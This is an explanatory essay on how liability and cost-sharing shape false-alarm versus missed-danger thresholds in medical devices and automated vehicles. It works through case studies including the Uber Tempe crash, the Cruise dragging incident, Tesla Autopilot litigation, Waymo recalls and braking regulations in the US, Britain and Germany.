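Tandem's Mobi insulin pump stops delivering insulin when it detects a blockage. In November 2026 the FDA announced a recall because some pumps falsely detected blockages and withheld insulin until the user responded to the alarm. Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths by late October, according to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026). An earlier recall of more than 17,700 pumps followed a software fault that made the pump wrongly detect a motor failure and stop. MedTech Dive reported four serious injuries in that case.

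A needless pump shutdown can injure identifiable people who may then sue, so liability gives a pump maker reason to avoid needless shutdowns as well as missed ones. But a glucose alarm that merely wakes someone every night is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit.

### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

Barbara Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days in 2013, more than 2.5 million in total. Most appeared only on a screen, but each bed still produced 187 audible alarms a day, about one every eight minutes. The researchers checked 12,671 alarms that had signaled abnormal heart rhythms and found that 89% were false.

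An alarm can also be accurate but unnecessary, as when a crying child's heart rate briefly rises. In a 2015 study, Christopher Bonafide and colleagues reviewed video from a children's hospital and judged that 87% of heart and breathing alarms in intensive care, and 99% on an ordinary ward, required no action. Nurses responded more slowly if the patient's monitor had produced more alarms requiring no action in the previous two hours. This supports the "crying wolf" model better than laboratory experiments do, although nurses may also have been slower because they knew which patients were stable.

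Doctors also override many of the drug-safety alerts on their computers. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found override rates between 49% and 96%. Many of those alerts were irrelevant, so overriding them was often right.

Some patients have died after hospital staff ignored alarms. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, received reports of 98 serious alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012, and 80 of the patients died. Hospitals report such events voluntarily, so the true number is probably much higher. The cases include alarms that staff missed, turned off or set badly. In 2014 the commission began requiring hospitals to manage their alarms.

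Hospitals can often reduce alarm noise themselves. Boston Medical Center changed the default heart-rate limits and other settings on the monitors in one cardiac unit, and audible alarms fell by 89%, from about 88,000 a week to 10,000. The staff reported no harm to patients from the changes, though a small increase in rare events could easily go undetected in a single unit.

### Why makers might choose sensitive settings

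A company that makes bedside monitors could be sued over a missed emergency, but nurses and patients bear nearly all the burden of its false alarms. Suppose the maker bears 1% of that burden and expects to pay for a quarter of the harm from misses. The threshold that is best for the maker would then be only 4% of the level that is best overall. The hospital could raise the threshold but may keep the default to avoid blame for a later miss, as the models of makers and users suggested.

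| Device | Who sets the threshold | Who bears most of the cost of a false alarm | Can patients sue the maker over the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedside monitor | Maker sets a default, hospital can change it | Nurses and patients | Usually |
| Epic's sepsis model | Hospital | Staff and patients | Unsettled |
| AED | Maker, within published limits | Patient | Generally not |
| Glucose monitor | Maker for the urgent alarm, user for most others | User | Usually, if it has 510(k) clearance |

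Makers of these devices have an incentive to set low thresholds because other people bear the false alarms, but none appears to have said publicly that it chose a threshold for this reason. Makers also have an innocent reason to set them low, since they don't know whether a monitor will be used on a healthy patient recovering from knee surgery or someone close to cardiac arrest. They may expect hospitals to adjust the default for their own patients.

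Epic's first sepsis model does not fit the theory well, because a company that wanted to avoid every miss would hardly recommend a threshold range in which the model missed two-thirds of cases. Contracts may help explain this. Ross Koppel and David Kreda reported in 2009 that medical records software companies often had contracts that shifted liability for errors to their customers, even when the software was at fault. If Epic's contracts are similar, the company bears little of the cost of missed cases or false alarms, and it would mainly care whether hospitals keep using the model.

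Hospitals have their own reasons to tolerate false alarms. A missed case of sepsis can lead to a malpractice suit and a worse quality score, while nurses handle most needless alerts during shifts the hospital already pays for. But hospitals act when the burden becomes too great. In spring 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital turned off alerts from Epic's first model because COVID-19 patients were triggering so many.

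Internal documents from lawsuits could show why makers choose their default alarm settings. Researchers could also compare defaults across countries, since several companies sell the same monitors in the United States and in countries where patients rarely sue. If the American defaults are more sensitive, liability is a plausible explanation. Identical defaults would be harder to interpret, because a company might choose its settings with American lawsuits in mind and use them everywhere.

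## Automated vehicles and the cost of false braking

A false alarm from a hospital monitor takes up a few minutes of a nurse's time, but a car that brakes needlessly can cause a crash, because the driver behind may hit it or swerve into the next lane. If the car instead brakes only when there is very little doubt that the shape ahead is a person, it may not stop in time.

The cost-loss rule gives a very low threshold for emergency braking. Suppose a needless emergency stop costs $1,000 on average, mostly because of occasional rear-end crashes, and hitting a pedestrian costs $10 million. The car should then brake hard whenever the chance of hitting a pedestrian exceeds one in 10,000. But a car in a city passes thousands of bags, shadows and people waiting at the curb, and it will brake too often for passengers to tolerate unless its software can put the risk from nearly all of them below that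 threshold.

A car can also wait for more information before braking. At 44 mph it covers about 20 meters a second, and with hard braking (7 meters per second squared) it needs about 28 meters to stop, so it has to start braking about 1.4 seconds before it would reach the person. Waiting until that point does little harm, but every tenth of a second of further delay raises the speed of the impact. Slowing down gently while the software processes more sensor data is far less disruptive than an emergency stop, so it makes sense at a lower probability.

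### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV running software by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group. A paid operator sat in the driver's seat and was supposed to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the timeline of the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

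| Seconds before impact | Speed | How the software classified Herzberg | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Nowhere, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Vehicle or unknown object, alternating | Nowhere or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Nowhere, then along the next lane |
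| 1.5 | 44 mph | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The software detected Herzberg in plenty of time but did not recognize that she was crossing the road. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded the record of her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. Its design also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. A lower braking threshold would have made little difference during the first four seconds, because the software was not predicting a collision.

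The braking rules mattered once the software recognized the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had limited how hard the car could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. If avoiding a collision required exceeding those limits, the software treated the situation as an emergency and suppressed braking for one second. During that second, it checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator had a chance to take over. The software did not alert the operator when the second began. Uber told the NTSB that it feared false alarms would make the car perform extreme maneuvers.

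After the one-second pause, the car would brake as hard as Uber's limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually. But by definition, an emergency was a case where braking within those limits was already too weak to prevent a collision, and the car kept moving toward the hazard during the pause. It would therefore rarely brake hard unless the hazard had changed during that second. In Tempe, the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

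Uber's limit on how quickly braking could build up was a problem in addition to the one-second pause. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds puts the car about 22 meters from Herzberg when the pause began. Braking immediately at 7 meters per second squared would have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph. With the limit, the car would still have been going at least 30 mph at impact, even without the pause. To stop in time, the software had to recognize the danger about 2.1 seconds before impact, compared with 1.4 seconds without the limit.

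The Volvo also had a factory system that could brake for pedestrians, but Uber's setup turned it off whenever Uber's software was driving. The companies gave two reasons, neither related to false alarms: the two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. When Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably optimistic because the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

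### Relying on a human monitor

In an emergency, Uber relied mainly on the operator. A reliable human monitor justifies a higher braking threshold because automatic braking then prevents less harm. If the operator would prevent 99% of collisions without help, L falls to a hundredth of its original value and the threshold in the opening example rises from 0.01% to 1%. The threshold rises only to 0.03% if the operator would prevent two-thirds of them.

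The operator in Tempe was looking down toward the center console for 34% of the time the car was moving. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. In a police test under the same lighting, an officer could see a pedestrian from 637 feet away.

Uber had reason to doubt that its operators were always watching the road. In less than a year it had caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy, though it seldom checked the video. It retrained nine and fired nine. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber had also cut the number of people in each test car from two to one less than five months before the crash.

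The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against their complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. It also criticized, in its findings, the design that prevented emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable and the decision to turn off Volvo's system without fully replacing it.

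These findings do not establish who was liable, because the NTSB does not assign fault and federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, so no jury decided whether the braking design was defective. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Prosecutors charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

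The utilities and monitor makers in earlier sections had a reason to shut down or sound an alarm too readily, because other people bore most of the cost. Uber, by contrast, designed its software to brake less readily. One explanation is that the company's customers or staff in the car feel every needless stop, which raises a, the company's share of the cost of false alarms, while a miss often injures a stranger. If a human monitor also takes much of the blame for misses, b falls and the private threshold rises further.

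The NTSB lists 37 crashes and other incidents involving Uber's cars in self-driving mode between September 2016 and the Tempe crash. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. It is unclear how many of these 25 followed needless braking. The driver behind usually gets the legal blame for such a crash, so Uber was probably more concerned about false braking causing rough rides and disrupting tests than about paying damages.

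Uber changed the software before it resumed testing nine months later. The new software keeps a record of an object's movements after reclassifying it, brakes up to its permitted limit even when that can only soften a collision, and leaves Volvo's system on. Fortune reported that Uber told the NTSB the new software would have started controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Most of that improvement must have come from the better forecast of Herzberg's path. Uber also limited its tests to 25 mph, which makes both kinds of error less dangerous.

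### When the safe response causes harm

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against the signal, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. It braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and made the car pull over, dragging the woman, who was trapped underneath, about 20 feet.

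Pulling over is often sensible after a minor collision, since a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause another crash. But the choice depends on the chance that someone is trapped under the car. Suppose staying put costs $500 on average in delays and further crashes, and driving over a trapped person costs $5 million. The car should then move only if that chance is below 0.01%. When the car has just hit something its software can't identify, the software will rarely be able to put the chance that low.

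Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and changed the software so that they would stay stopped after a crash like this one. It estimated that without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles, so a company could test its cars for years without seeing one.

California had already suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) also accused Cruise of withholding information, because the company had not at first disclosed the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024. Losing permission to operate probably mattered far more to Cruise than the damages it owed to one victim.

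### Tesla's problems with both errors

Tesla has faced complaints about unnecessary braking as well as lawsuits over cars that failed to brake. In 2022 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation after hundreds of Tesla owners reported sudden braking on clear roads, which owners call phantom braking. The investigation covered about 400,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars, according to Automotive Fleet, which also describes similar complaints about some Hondas and Mazdas. The same year, a Tesla owner in San Francisco filed a proposed class action over phantom braking, mainly for repair costs and the cars' lost value. Tesla had recalled about 11,700 cars in 2021 because a software update caused false collision warnings and braking.

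The largest verdict concerns a missed danger. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo (Insurance Journal, 2026).

McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed. This override protects against false braking, because a driver who presses the accelerator usually has a reason to keep going. But it also disables automatic braking for a driver who is not looking at the road. The case was about more than when the car should brake, because the plaintiffs argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and should not have let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for.

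In August 2025 a jury set compensatory damages at about $129 million and held Tesla responsible for a third and McGee for the rest. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which brought Tesla's total to about $243 million. This was the first American verdict to hold Tesla liable for a death linked to Autopilot, according to WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, a law firm's defense-side analysis.

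Tesla's total is about 1.9 times the compensatory damages, so b is about 1.9 for this crash. It could still be right or too low on average. If Tesla paid this multiple after 53% of such crashes and nothing after the others, its average b would be 1. In practice, many victims settle or never sue, and juries often blame only the driver. Without the punitive damages, Tesla's b would be at most a third, even if every similar case ended the same way.

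The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla's conduct was not reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. A coalition of business groups objects that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features that are not industry standard. The appeal is pending, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

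Legislators could reduce Tesla's b without waiting for the court. Electrek reports that a Florida bill would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages only in narrow circumstances. The bill died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can reintroduce it. Meanwhile, NHTSA's investigation of how Tesla's driving software performs in poor visibility has expanded to cover 3.2 million vehicles.

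### Driverless taxis and when to stop

Companies recalled driverless taxis for both kinds of error in 2025 and 2026, although mostly for misses. In this selection, the remedy was usually a software update:

| Date | Company | Problem | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Zoox | Braked hard unexpectedly | False alarm |
| May 2025 | Waymo | Hit gates and chains | Miss |
| December 2025 | Waymo | Drove past stopped school buses | Miss |
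| June 2026 | Waymo | Entered closed freeway construction zones | Miss |
| November 2026 | Waymo | Entered closed freeway lanes | Miss |
| November 2026 | Waymo | Did not stay stopped for police hand signals | Miss |

In 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation after motorcyclists ran into the back of two Zoox test vehicles that had braked suddenly. Zoox, which Amazon owns, later recalled 258 vehicles. A needless stop that only delays people is unlikely to lead to a recall, because American law requires one only for an unreasonable safety risk or a violation of a safety standard.

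Needless stops can still disrupt a city. In December 2025, a blackout in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals, and many Waymo cars stopped at intersections and blocked traffic. Waymo said its cars normally treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation, and that a surge of requests had caused delays. It then changed the software so that cars would cross more decisively during an outage. Eleven months later, Waymo recalled its cars because they did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. There is no evidence that the software change caused this problem, but the two events show why making cars stop more or less readily is not enough.

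ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reports that after a June recall of almost 4,000 vehicles, Waymo had eleven more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November. In another case, a Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California's DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that a later recall covers all 4,488 vehicles and that Waymo is still working on a permanent fix.

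None of the eleven incidents caused a collision or an injury, so Waymo probably owed no damages for them. The regulator penalized near misses that liability law would not have. A ban also has drawbacks that fall on passengers rather than the DMV. Waymo says its cars are in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and if that holds on freeways, some passengers who switch to ordinary cars will be less safe. The ban is worthwhile only if the danger to road workers outweighs this added risk and the slower trips.

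### The American braking standard

NHTSA's Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127) requires automatic emergency braking on nearly all new cars and light trucks. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) summarizes its requirements. A car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. It must also brake automatically at up to 90 mph when a collision with a vehicle is imminent, and at up to 45 mph for a pedestrian. NHTSA estimates that the standard would prevent at least 360 deaths and over 24,000 injuries a year.

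The standard also tests for false activation by having the car drive over a steel plate in the road and between two parked cars. In both tests, the system may add no more than a slight deceleration. The manufacturer can't sell a model that fails and has to recall cars that turn out not to comply, so both kinds of error are costly. But the tests for false braking are much less demanding. A car that brakes for no reason once every 10,000 miles could easily pass both, yet a typical American owner would experience this about once a year.

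Automakers argue that the standard will cause more phantom braking (Boigon, 2024, *New AEB rule will cause more phantom braking automakers say*), and their trade association says it will lead to more rear-end crashes. The association sued in January 2025, but the case is on hold while the government reconsiders the rule. Automakers also have an interest in avoiding the cost of better sensors. Their prediction would be easier to judge if they published how often their current systems brake needlessly.

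The deadline for most manufacturers is still 1 September 2029, but on 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving it to 1 September 2031. According to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, preliminary tests showed that 2025 models still have trouble avoiding collisions at high speed and in poor light. The agency is also asking for data on false activations and the dangers of unexpected braking. A safety group quoted in Perez's (2026) *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* calls the delay unnecessary and says it "further imperils the safety of all who use our roadways".

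Under federal law, complying with a vehicle safety standard does not exempt anyone from liability in court. A carmaker that meets FMVSS 127 could still be sued over a pedestrian its system failed to detect. The standard therefore limits how high the braking threshold can be, but carmakers still have a reason to set it lower.

### Britain and Germany

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a standard for the car's driving as a whole. Ministers must write safety principles designed to make self-driving cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Such drivers avoid both hitting pedestrians and braking hard for shadows, so both errors count. But because the comparison is about safety, a needless stop matters mainly if it endangers someone. The Act gives no braking threshold, and a company could allow slightly more of one error if that greatly reduced the other.

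In Britain, the company that obtains authorization for the car, often its manufacturer, answers to the regulator for how the car drives, and can be fined or lose the authorization. The person in the driver's seat is not criminally responsible for how the car drives itself, so a company that had promised the car needed no monitoring could not leave someone in Vasquez's position to take the blame. Under a 2018 law, the car's insurer pays people injured in a crash that a self-driving car causes, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. The insurer would have to pay whether the car hit a pedestrian or injured people in a pileup by braking for nothing. The government has been aiming to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

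Germany holds the keeper of a vehicle strictly liable for injuries and property damage the vehicle causes while in operation, so the victim does not have to prove fault. The main exception is harm caused by an extraordinary outside event. The keeper is whoever runs the vehicle at their own expense, usually the owner or, for a driverless taxi, the operating company. The law caps liability for deaths and injuries at €10 million per crash involving automated driving, twice the usual limit. The keeper must have insurance, so in practice the insurer pays.

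A miss and a false stop that injures a passenger are therefore both costly to a German keeper and its insurer. When two vehicles collide, courts divide the loss according to how much each contributed. German traffic rules forbid braking hard without a compelling reason but also require the driver behind to keep a safe distance, so each side may bear part of the loss from a rear-end crash. This raises the keeper's *a* for needless stops that cause crashes. The keeper owes no damages for a needless stop that only delays people.

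A taxi company that writes its own software has a direct reason to respond to these rules. A family that owns an automated car can't change the braking threshold, so liability affects the manufacturer only through insurance prices, sales, or insurers' claims, including claims under the EU's new product liability law.

### What crash reports can and cannot measure

The Tempe report shows in unusual detail how a rule against false alarms can delay braking, because investigators had the software's classifications and plans for every fraction of a second. But the report cannot show whether the rule was a mistake on average, because it does not count how often suppressing the brakes prevented a needless stop during the about 50,000 trips Uber's cars had made on the same route.

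A crash report cannot isolate the effect of liability. Uber changed its software after a death, a settlement, a suspended permit and worldwide criticism, all within days of one another, and no similar company went through the same events under a different liability rule. Investigators also choose serious crashes to study, so their reports contain many misses and very few harmless false alarms.

Driving in the United States causes a little over one death per 100 million miles, so researchers would need nearly 30 billion miles under each of two liability rules to reliably detect that one reduced deaths by 20%, even if nothing else differed. Needless hard stops are much more common. If cars made one every 1,000 miles, researchers could detect a 20% change with roughly 350,000 miles under each rule, or somewhat more if the stops came in clusters. Companies can count these stops in their logs,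 but federal crash-reporting rules do not require them to disclose a needless stop that causes no crash.
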